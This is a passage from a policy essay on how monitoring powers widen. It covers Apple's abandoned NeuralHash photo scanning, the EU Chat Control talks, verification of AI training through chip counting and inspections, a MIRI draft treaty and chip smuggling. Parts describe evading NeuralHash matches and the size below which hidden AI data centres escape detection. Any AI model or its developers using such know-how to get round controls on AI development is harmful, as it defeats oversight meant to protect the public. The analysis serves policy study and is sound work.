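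This calculation treats the errors as independent, but they would not be entirely so. Somebody who took 40 nearly identical photos of one scene might get 40 false matches or none. The second hash and the human reviewer were meant to catch such cases. The threshold would also miss a person with 20 known abuse images.

Within two weeks of Apple's announcement in August 2021, a programmer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing Apple software and published instructions for running it. The security blog Educated Guesswork discussed two kinds of attack that followed, altering a picture so that it no longer matched and making a harmless picture match. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one.

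Forged matches were a less serious problem than evasion. An attacker would have had to get 30 of them into the victim's photo library and past a second hash that was not on the phone. A reviewer would then have seen that the pictures were harmless. Evasion was harder to prevent because no later check would have looked at a photo that failed to match. An offender who knew how the system worked could also have switched off iCloud Photos. Like many police methods, the system would mostly have caught careless people.

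### The list that nobody can inspect

Better hashing would not answer the main objection, which is that a phone that can search for abuse images can search for anything whose hash is on the list. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), published that October by 14 researchers, including several of the inventors of modern cryptography, makes this argument and adds that users cannot tell what is on the list. It says that "only policy decisions" keep the scanning to abuse images, and that a software update could extend it from pictures to text or speech. It calls this "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed", and argues that the law should treat it like wiretapping.

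Secrecy is unusually hard to avoid here because possessing abuse images is a crime in many countries, so an outsider cannot check a list of them by looking at the images. Apple could not have checked either, because NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may lawfully hold them. Apple would have received numbers and had to trust that they came from the right pictures.

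Apple had anticipated much of this. No single government could add a protest poster to the list, because a body under another government would have to submit the same hash. Every customer in the world would get the same list and could check their phone's copy against a fingerprint that Apple would publish. Auditors could confirm that Apple had added nothing to the hashes that both bodies supplied. If a poster still got through, the reviewer would see that it did not show abuse and file no report. Apple promised to refuse any government that asked it to add other images or to have its reviewers report them.

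These protections are serious safeguards against a secret change. Human review is probably the best, since corrupting the list would achieve nothing unless somebody also corrupted the reviewers. The protections are much weaker against a government that requires a change by law. Two governments might readily agree to add terrorist propaganda to the list, and Apple generally obeys the laws of countries where it sells phones. In 2018 it moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a company owned by a Chinese provincial government.

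This kind of drift has already happened in Britain. In 2004 the telecoms company BT built a system, usually called Cleanfeed, to block web pages on the Internet Watch Foundation's list of child abuse material. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT use the same technology to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The court agreed, partly because the system already existed and adding another site would cost little. The change was public and approved by a judge, so it isn't function creep in Koops's sense, but it is consistent with the drift claim.

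Apple paused its plan in September 2021, before *Bugs in our Pockets* came out, and dropped it in December 2022. It explained why in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted the scanning back. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everybody's stored photos would give data thieves new ways in, and that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance and a desire to search other encrypted systems. Apple had put considerable effort into designing the system to meet its critics' concerns, but had come to share their view of it.

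### What child-protection bodies want

The people who want scanning are mainly concerned about victims, not surveillance. Each known image records the abuse of a real child, and survivors live knowing that strangers are still exchanging it. Phoenix 11, a group of survivors, complained in *We Are Those Children* that academics who criticised the European plans appeared not to have consulted any survivors. In December 2024 a survivor sued Apple for abandoning its scanning system, on behalf of a group that her lawyers put at 2,680 people.

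Companies that scan also report far more than companies that do not. In 2020 Facebook sent NCMEC about 20 million reports and Apple sent 265. Facebook's figure overstates the number of offenders, because much of the material is repeated. When Facebook examined two months of its reports from late 2020, it found that over 90 per cent of the material was the same as or very similar to what it had reported before. Copies of six videos made up more than half of the material. This repetition also shows that a list of known images can catch a large amount of material.

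The detection claim is largely true for some offenders. Nobody is likely to find a person who keeps known images privately, pays for nothing and never meets an undercover officer without searching the place where the images are, and that search has to cover everyone who uses the service. But police can use targeted means to find people who trade images on a website. In the Welcome to Video case, investigators traced Bitcoin payments to a site in South Korea, seized its server and used its records to identify customers. By October 2019, police had arrested 337 people in 38 countries.

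### Chat Control from 2022 to 2026

The European Union has argued for more than four years over whether to require such searches. In December 2020 a legal change brought messaging and webmail services under EU confidentiality rules, which removed the legal basis for voluntary scanning. A temporary exemption restored it in 2021. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law, which critics soon named "Chat Control". Article 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022) objected that governments could compel even end-to-end encrypted services to scan what their users sent.

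The European Parliament rejected compulsory scanning of encrypted messages, and so did the member states after years of negotiation (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position that dropped the explicit duty to scan. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) feared that companies would still face pressure to scan "voluntarily".

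Meanwhile, the temporary exemption was about to expire, and the Commission asked for two more years. Parliament wanted a shorter extension and would have allowed searches for new images or grooming (an adult's attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes) only in response to a specific report. Talks failed, and on 26 March 2026 Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exemption lapsed on 3 April.

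It came back in July, after what Rudl calls a political manoeuvre by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the new rules last until 3 April 2028 and do not apply to end-to-end encrypted services. Companies that scan must publish their error rates and delete data from suspected cases within 12 months. The preamble, published in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, including those whose messages match nothing.

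The Council and Parliament now disagree over who should choose the people to scan. The Council wants to let companies scan all their users, as the temporary rules do. Parliament wants to compel companies to scan, but only the accounts of named suspects.

| Text | Whose messages | What the software looks for | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, May 2022 | All users of a service that receives an order | Known images, new images and grooming | Included |
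| Temporary rules, July 2026 | All users, if the company chooses | Abuse images and grooming | Excluded |
| Parliament's negotiators, November 2026 | Named users, with a judge's approval | Known images only | Excluded |
| Irish presidency's proposal, late November 2026 | All users, if the company chooses | Still in dispute | No explicit exclusion |

The last row shows the newest development. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association thinks this could permit client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The Internet Watch Foundation has told the Irish government that children's safety online is at risk without a prompt agreement (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise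 EU law*). Negotiators are due to meet on 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary rules will continue to apply.

### Known images, new images and grooming

Much of the European argument concerns how far the software should go beyond known images. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026) summarises a German diplomatic cable, according to which at least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. France and Hungary consider detecting grooming essential. In the same discussions, Spain pointed out that a Spanish group had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. But if an outside group could find the videos, they are poor evidence that anybody needs to scan private messages.

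A list of hashes cannot find a new image or a grooming conversation. Finding those requires software that classifies the content, and it makes many more mistakes. Suppose Europeans send a billion pictures a day through services that scan. At one false match per million, a hash list would flag 1,000 innocent pictures a day, which a small team could check. A program that wrongly flagged one picture in a thousand would flag a million innocent pictures a day. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his sick toddler for a doctor. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

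Scientists who oppose the law sometimes treat detecting known images and detecting new ones as a single task. In an open letter of September 2025, quoted in Muffett's *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*, they wrote that no filter could detect known and new images with acceptable accuracy across hundreds of millions of users. This is convincing for new images, but Apple's test suggests that a well-designed system for known images would flag very few innocent people, although it would still miss offenders who took precautions. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists signed another letter before the member states' ambassadors met on 2 December 2026.

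Opponents of scanning everyone raise legal objections that do not depend on error rates. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would be unlawful and would fail in court. The German Bar Association wants to require concrete suspicion and a judge's order before anyone searches private messages, and to protect what clients tell their lawyers. Those demands amount to targeted monitoring, which, as child-protection bodies rightly say, would not detect offenders whom nobody suspects. In *IWF urges EU leaders to act now on child sexual abuse* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, on behalf of 109 organisations, blames political deadlock for putting children at risk.

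### Keeping the rules fixed

Cryptography can guarantee what a scanning system reveals only while the system's rules stay fixed. Under Apple's list, threshold and software, even Apple could not have learned which photos matched in an account below the threshold, but no mathematics could guarantee that all three would stay the same. SecureDNA's hazard list has the same weakness, and confidential checks on AI chips would too.

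Some designs make changes easier to notice. In 2023 the computer scientists Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer published three additions to systems like Apple's. Outside groups could certify that they had approved the list, and anyone could verify the certificate without seeing the images. The operator could prove that a particular lawful picture was not on the list. The system would eventually notify users it had wrongly flagged. The second addition would let a newspaper check that a cartoon of the president was not a target, but it only helps with pictures that someone thinks to ask about, and nobody can ask about every lawful picture.

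A stronger version of Apple's rule of two would require more bodies to approve each change. Phones could, for example, refuse any list not signed by at least five of seven bodies. This would make the list much harder to corrupt, provided the bodies were independent, but it would also slow the addition of newly confirmed abuse images. However, Apple writes the software that checks the signatures, so a government that could force Apple to change the list could also force it to remove the check.

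A change to the phone's software would at least have to go out in an operating system that every customer receives and researchers can take apart. The NSA's reinterpretation of "relevant" stayed secret for seven years, and a software change would be much harder to hide for that long. But publicity does not stop a legislature that acts openly. The EU's temporary rules excluded encrypted messages in July 2026, and by the end of November the Irish presidency was proposing to leave that exclusion out of the permanent law.

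## Hidden AI data centres and limits on small training runs

Very few organisations can train a leading AI model, whereas anyone's phone could hold an illegal image. Training is the long computation that sets the numbers inside a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says it may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. As long as a dangerous model needs that many chips, a monitor can count chips instead of watching people.

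### Why chips are easier to count than microbes

Chips are more like uranium than bacteria in that they do not reproduce. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for such chips in the coming years, because the process is too large and complicated.

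Large training sites also need a lot of electricity. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws about 100 megawatts continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, although the estimate probably omits some in China and some that companies run for themselves. An inspectorate that made as many visits as the IAEA does could inspect each of these data centres about twice a year.

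### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

An inspector inside a data centre still has to find out what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. Drawing on 18 interviews with experts, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check, which they call layers, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
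|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems, and suppliers that the other side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, and software compares it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters show how much computing took place, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Engineers still have to build and install the equipment |
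| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Each layer, once complete, is meant to be enough to verify an agreement by itself. If all six failed independently and each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it about 98 per cent of the time. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the first three until engineers have solved a long list of problems. On the same assumptions, the other three would expose a violation 87.5 per cent of the time, but they are not really independent, because a government that can keep its staff loyal weakens all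 three at once.

The proposals cover only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which keeps verification practical and leaves smaller projects alone. Baker and colleagues still warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They note that better lie detectors would help with interviews but would be easy to abuse. They are wary of any monitoring device that can switch chips off, and suggest that several parties should have to approve its use.

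### Where detection stops working

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory asked in July 2026 how small a violation could become before enforcement fails. They divide enforcement into three problems: stopping the owners of known chips from misusing them, ensuring new chips go only to monitored facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden.

They think the first two problems can be solved even for small violations. Inspectors can monitor known chips one by one and cut the power to a site if they cannot tell what it is doing. If new chips go missing, governments can halt production at a handful of factories. The paper considers only what is technically possible, so these answers assume that governments are willing to shut down a very valuable industry. It leaves out ordinary graphics cards and does not work out how the United States and China would check each other.

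Finding hidden chips gets much harder below about 10 megawatts, or the computing capacity of 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size can fit into 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have. A site with a tenth of that capacity can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel.

The evidence for this floor is thin and comes mainly from one program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In tests, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A program that could find half of all such small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their paper, gives the same figure of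 10,000 H100-equivalents as the approximate size above which governments could enforce a pause in AI development. Deliberate concealment raises the floor, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Public records can reveal more than satellites do. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It matched only 15 per cent to the buildings that hold them. A government could locate more, because Epoch AI looked only for very large sites, and a government can require known owners to disclose where their chips are.

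Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million chips to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten secret sites with 100,000 chips each, so public records alone are far from enough to rule out a violation. But the obvious next step is to examine sales records, building permits and the staff of a fairly small industry. None of that requires data about people who have never bought an AI chip, so the detection claim is false for training on today's scale.

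### A treaty with very low limits

Some people want a treaty with limits far below the detection floor. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, including Peter Barnett, drafted one at MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction, and want to prevent its development for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and make up its Executive Council.

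The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer hands over the code and data for review, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

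The cap is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for further training of existing models. These limits are strict by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Scher and colleagues set the limits so low because nobody can predict how much computing a dangerous model would need, and because better methods keep reducing the amount.

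The draft also requires owners to register any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a declared facility. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Sixteen of these chips, running low-precision arithmetic at half their top speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

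The draft's main text gives governments 120 days to locate and register all of these clusters, but an appendix allows two years for those with 16 to 100 chips. The longer period seems more realistic. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 10,000 chips relatively easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. They would rely on mandatory reporting, sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, since a cluster of 16 chips draws only about as much power as two electric cars charging at home.

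A country that suspects another of hiding chips can request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. No single member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can do that. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries rely on their own spies. As in nuclear control, narrow inspections would then depend on much broader intelligence gathering.

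### Which provisions reach individuals

The limits on research would affect individuals most directly. They would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, and improvements to AI chips. An international office would decide which work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Governments could not fund, teach or publish banned research, and would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not make AI more capable in general.

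To check compliance, the coalition could interview people who have done restricted research or work in related fields, and monitor where they are employed. It could also place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. In 1946, the planners of nuclear control hoped to avoid such scrutiny of scientists by putting the uranium industry under international ownership.

Whether interviewing AI specialists counts as targeted monitoring depends on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Interviewing a few thousand specialists would leave nearly everyone else alone. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and any of them could develop a new training method. The first time someone outside the interviewed group did so,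 there would be strong pressure to interview more people.

Under other provisions, governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and police might pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers. Before a challenge inspection, officials could also inspect people leaving the suspected site.

The draft gives whistleblowers much better protection than it gives other researchers. Whistleblowers could report anonymously and claim asylum abroad, governments could not punish them or their families, and contracts could not bar them from speaking. For researchers who are merely under observation, the draft promises that penalties will be proportionate and that reports will keep sensitive information confidential as far as possible. These researchers can also ask the research office to clarify or change its rules. The article on checking research includes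 no right to refuse an interview, no time limit on monitoring a person's employment and no appeal to a court, which leaves all three to national law.

A researcher's home government may also supervise interviews to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. This is a reasonable protection in a free country, but if the government is running a secret programme, a researcher who wants to expose it has to speak in front of an official.

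### When fewer chips are enough

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but think the alternative is worse. They warn that if methods keep improving, ordinary home computers will eventually become dangerous, and say that monitoring them would be "certainly not morally desirable". In effect, they accept that the detection claim could become true of AI, and want to restrict a small group of researchers now to prevent that.

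If a capability takes N chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will take n chips after ln(N/n) / ln(r) years. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a banned capability that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 after about two years and 16 after about eight.

More recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

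| Yearly fall | Basis | Time to reach 10,000 chips | Time to reach 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 2.1 years | 8.0 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 year | 3.8 years |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months | 2.2 years |

Other estimates vary just as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a twofold to sixfold fall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold, but individual results range from twofold to 400-fold, and it calls its own method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest overall rate. At that rate, the requirement would reach 16 chips in about two years. A treaty that lasted decades would have to work at any of these rates.

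There are good reasons to expect the last part of the fall to be slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern type of network was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues at larger scales, small clusters would benefit less than the headline rates suggest. Some of these studies also measure how quickly later developers match a capability that others have already reached, sometimes by learning from the earlier model's output. The compute needed for a capability that nobody has yet reached may not fall as quickly. All the estimates also come from a period when research was unrestricted, so a ban that people mostly obeyed would slow the fall.

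### Chips registered before the fall

Registered chips stay under monitoring no matter how little computing a dangerous model comes to need. So if no new chips escape monitoring, inspectors need to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement starts. The drop in computing needed is a problem mainly because of chips the inspectors missed in that search and clusters too small to require registration.

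Suppose a government keeps 5,000 chips out of the first register, when a banned capability needs 100,000. If the number needed falls threefold each year, those chips will be enough after 2.7 years, or after 1.3 years if it falls tenfold. This is the best argument for setting the registration limit as low as 16 chips. Authorities would have to find small clusters while they were still harmless, when the sales records were recent and the sellers were still in business.

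Unregistered chips also wear out, but probably not fast enough to solve the problem. Suppose a million chips are missing and a quarter of those still working fail each year. After four years, about 316,000 still work. But if the number of chips needed for a given project falls by two-thirds each year, a project that first needed 100,000 chips needs only about 1,235 by then. The missing chips could supply ten such projects at the start and 256 after four years.

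The smallest detectable amount of computing may rise during the same period. Satellites detect buildings and heat, not computing, so if new chips did twice as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt site would hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s instead of 10,000. This is one reason the draft restricts research on more efficient chips as well as on training methods.

### After somebody trains a dangerous model

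These calculations concern training, but running a finished model takes far less hardware. Barnett says a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a single cluster of only a few. The largest publicly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A trained model can be copied as easily as any other file, so once it exists, controlling it looks more like controlling a pathogen than uranium. Nobody has yet found a way to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted.

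Governments would then have to monitor how people use AI as well as how companies train it. They might check that chips ran only approved models, or look for forbidden work such as weapons design. Barnett thinks this may be too difficult, so he stresses the need to stop the training.

Training could also become harder to monitor if developers learned to spread it effectively over many small clusters. Barnett suggests responses including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the registration limit, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. The first two would still be controls on hardware, but the third could mean examining the traffic of millions of customers to find a few violators, which is very close to society-wide surveillance. Barnett mentions it only as a possibility and concedes that skilled opponents might defeat it, but it shows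 how controls on chips could expand into monitoring everyone's internet traffic.

### Whether an enforced pause risks tyranny

Opponents of an AI pause made a similar point in a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nora Belrose argued that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, much as Tabarrok argued about a world surveillance state. Matthew Barnett, who is not the Barnett at MIRI, objected that enforcement of an indefinite pause would have to become steadily more intrusive as computing becomes cheaper and methods improve.

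The strength of this objection depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. If the number of chips needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, one that once needed 100,000 chips would need about 400 after five years. Registration and inspection could probably still work at that scale, at least in countries that cooperated. If the number fell tenfold each year, the same capability would need a single chip, and inspectors would have to monitor every small business with a good computer. Scher and colleagues want a pause that could last for decades, so their proposal depends on the research ban working very well.

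Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised data centres, monitored training and lists of researchers, but they reply mainly that continuing without an agreement is more dangerous. A company that built an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled economic and military power, with little to prevent them from keeping it. This is a serious answer if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off or impossible, the world would have accepted the dangers of the control system to prevent a tyranny that would not have happened anyway.

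They also suggest safeguards, including narrow legal powers, openness, and control by several countries. The draft provides some of these. The United States and China are rivals, and each could veto the other's amendments to the treaty, so they would not amount to a world government. But other states could only recommend amendments. The head of the technical body could tighten the training limits or widen the research ban immediately if delay posed a security risk, although the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

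The treaty would have no end date and would be very hard to leave. A departing state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters. It could still face sabotage or military attack if others had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. States that refuse the IAEA's Additional Protocol face far milder consequences. The tyranny objection is therefore stronger against this draft than against a temporary pause that states could leave.

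Peter Barnett's argument for acting early is also a partial reply to Belrose. If governments track chips now and limit their spread, he argues, they can restrain AI later at lower cost. If they wait until dangerous models run on small clusters, the only remaining controls may be the intrusive ones Belrose fears. The argument is persuasive for chip records, which cost little and reveal little about most people. It is weaker for a permanent research ban, which restricts people immediately to avoid surveillance that might never become necessary.

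### Smuggled chips

American export controls already test how well governments can track chips. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The danger depends on the absolute number, and 450,000 chips would fill 45 sites at the detection floor, even though they are only about 2 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count.

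On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. Senators from both parties asked about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang acknowledged that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but that both Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating.

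The smuggling shows a weakness in relying on a chokepoint. Nvidia knows who buys its chips, but its sales records do not show where the chips go next. The estimate covers years when tracking was fairly loose, so a stricter system might do much better. Still, anyone who proposes to account for every cluster of more than 16 chips should explain how hundreds of thousands of chips got through controls that the US government wanted to enforce.

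### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks on where exported chips end up. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three possible methods: inspecting the buyer's facility, having the company attest to the location, or having the chip send signals. In November 2026, the bill was one of three chip security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence act.

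In one version of the signal method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Networks are often slow, so a late reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away and can only give officials a reason to inspect.

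The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Foster has no written record of this, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

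The bill may achieve less than its supporters hope. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. That version requires a security mechanism on exported chips within a year of becoming law, but periodic audits would satisfy this requirement. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the text does not require surprise visits, so a buyer could prepare for the auditors. The objection seems right, since nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for the same reason.

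### Whether export control is widening

The controls are already widening in some respects. They began as limits on sales to particular countries, but the bill would cover chips exported to any foreign country, because smugglers use intermediaries. Buyers in friendly countries would therefore be monitored, mainly to catch diversion to China. Mollman reports that lawmakers also worry about Chinese companies using restricted chips remotely in data centres elsewhere. Stopping that would require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do, and perhaps what they are computing.

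So far, this expansion has stayed within the original purpose of keeping advanced chips from China and a few other countries, and Congress is debating it in public. A location check shows where a chip is but not what its owner uses it for, and it covers equipment that hardly any private citizen owns.

Barnett's proposals would also change the purpose of location verification from enforcing export rules to helping governments restrain AI development later. He wants new chips to verify their location continuously and to stop working if they cannot. Whoever controlled this system could then switch off computers around the world. Baker and colleagues want several parties to share control of this kind of device.

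Barnett also recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing from large data centres. This would keep the chips easy to count, but it would let a few companies see work that customers now do on their own machines.

Barnett argues that governments would need largely the same monitoring to slow frontier AI development, or to make developers use particular safety techniques, as they would to halt it. An agreement to slow development could still set much higher limits than the MIRI draft and leave small clusters alone. Proposals that rely on lawsuits or on companies' own safety reports might not need comprehensive monitoring of training, but they would give rival governments much less assurance.

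A fixed limit could also bring more people under the controls without any new decision, as inflation did with bank reporting. If the price of computing halved every two years, a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents that cost 500,000 dollars in 2025 would cost about 16,000 dollars in 2035, and many small firms and some hobbyists would own one. The draft's restrictions on chip research might slow this. But the draft also says officials may need to lower the limit to eight, which would bring in still more owners.

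## Why some monitoring powers widen and others stay narrow

Some monitoring spreads because prices change, but most expansion requires someone to make a further decision, so the question is why an earlier decision made the later one easier. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will adopt decision B, which you oppose. A clear line between A and B offers little protection, because those other people will choose where to draw it.

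### Cheap reuse

Volokh's simplest mechanism is cost. Suppose 20 per cent of voters oppose police cameras on street lamps, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 per cent want cameras with it, but 30 per cent of each of the last two groups think cameras are too expensive. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42 per cent of the vote and fails, but one for plain cameras gets 56 per cent and passes. A few years later the cameras are already up, so cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition wins with 60 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind about it. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the system they opposed.

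This result depends on how many supporters objected to the cost. If fewer than about 17 per cent had objected, face recognition would have passed at the first vote. If more than 37.5 per cent had, the cameras would never have gone up. The first step therefore matters only when the wider system is popular but expensive to build from nothing. This is true of many monitoring systems, and stored data is the extreme case, since a new search of an existing database costs almost nothing. Prins, de Vries and colleagues (2011), in *Function creep en privacy*, count linking two databases with different purposes as function creep, and such linking need not involve collecting new data.

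Adopting a narrow monitoring power can also remove legal obstacles to a wider one. Volokh's example is gun registration, which would probably give the police grounds to search registered owners' homes if a later law banned their guns. Officials also learn from running a small system, which makes a larger one look less risky.

### Evasion and broad wording

Volokh once wrote a newspaper article in favour of cameras that photograph drivers who go through red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could hide their faces with floppy hats and sunglasses. Legislators would then come under pressure to fine the car's owner, whoever was driving. Many people who would have thought that unfair at first might accept it later, because they dislike seeing others flout the law.

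If targeted monitoring misses many violators, people can cite every publicised failure as a reason to widen it. Banks must report customers who split deposits, because splitting defeats the cash threshold, and the proposed American chip law covers friendly countries because smugglers use intermediaries. A narrow control that catches most cheats should face less pressure to widen.

Broad wording in a law lets officials use a power for new purposes without another vote. American police could use secret searches in drug cases, and British councils could watch parents, because the original laws allowed it. *When governments take counterterrorism policy into other policy areas* (Oxford University Press, 2016) gives an Australian example. A 2015 law required internet providers to keep data about their customers for two years. The government defended this mainly as a way to prevent terrorism, but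 the agencies that could apply for the data included the customs service and the companies regulator. Dozens of other bodies, including local councils, later obtained telecoms data through an older law that Parliament had left in place.

Koops argues in *The concept of function creep* that people use the term to demand a debate that nobody has held. His remedy, as Kornweitz summarises it, is for those responsible for a system to review regularly what it does and argue openly for any change. This would help with a secret reinterpretation such as the NSA's reading of "relevant", but much less with a law that was broad from the start or an expansion that a legislature had debated and wanted.

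### Crises and the ratchet

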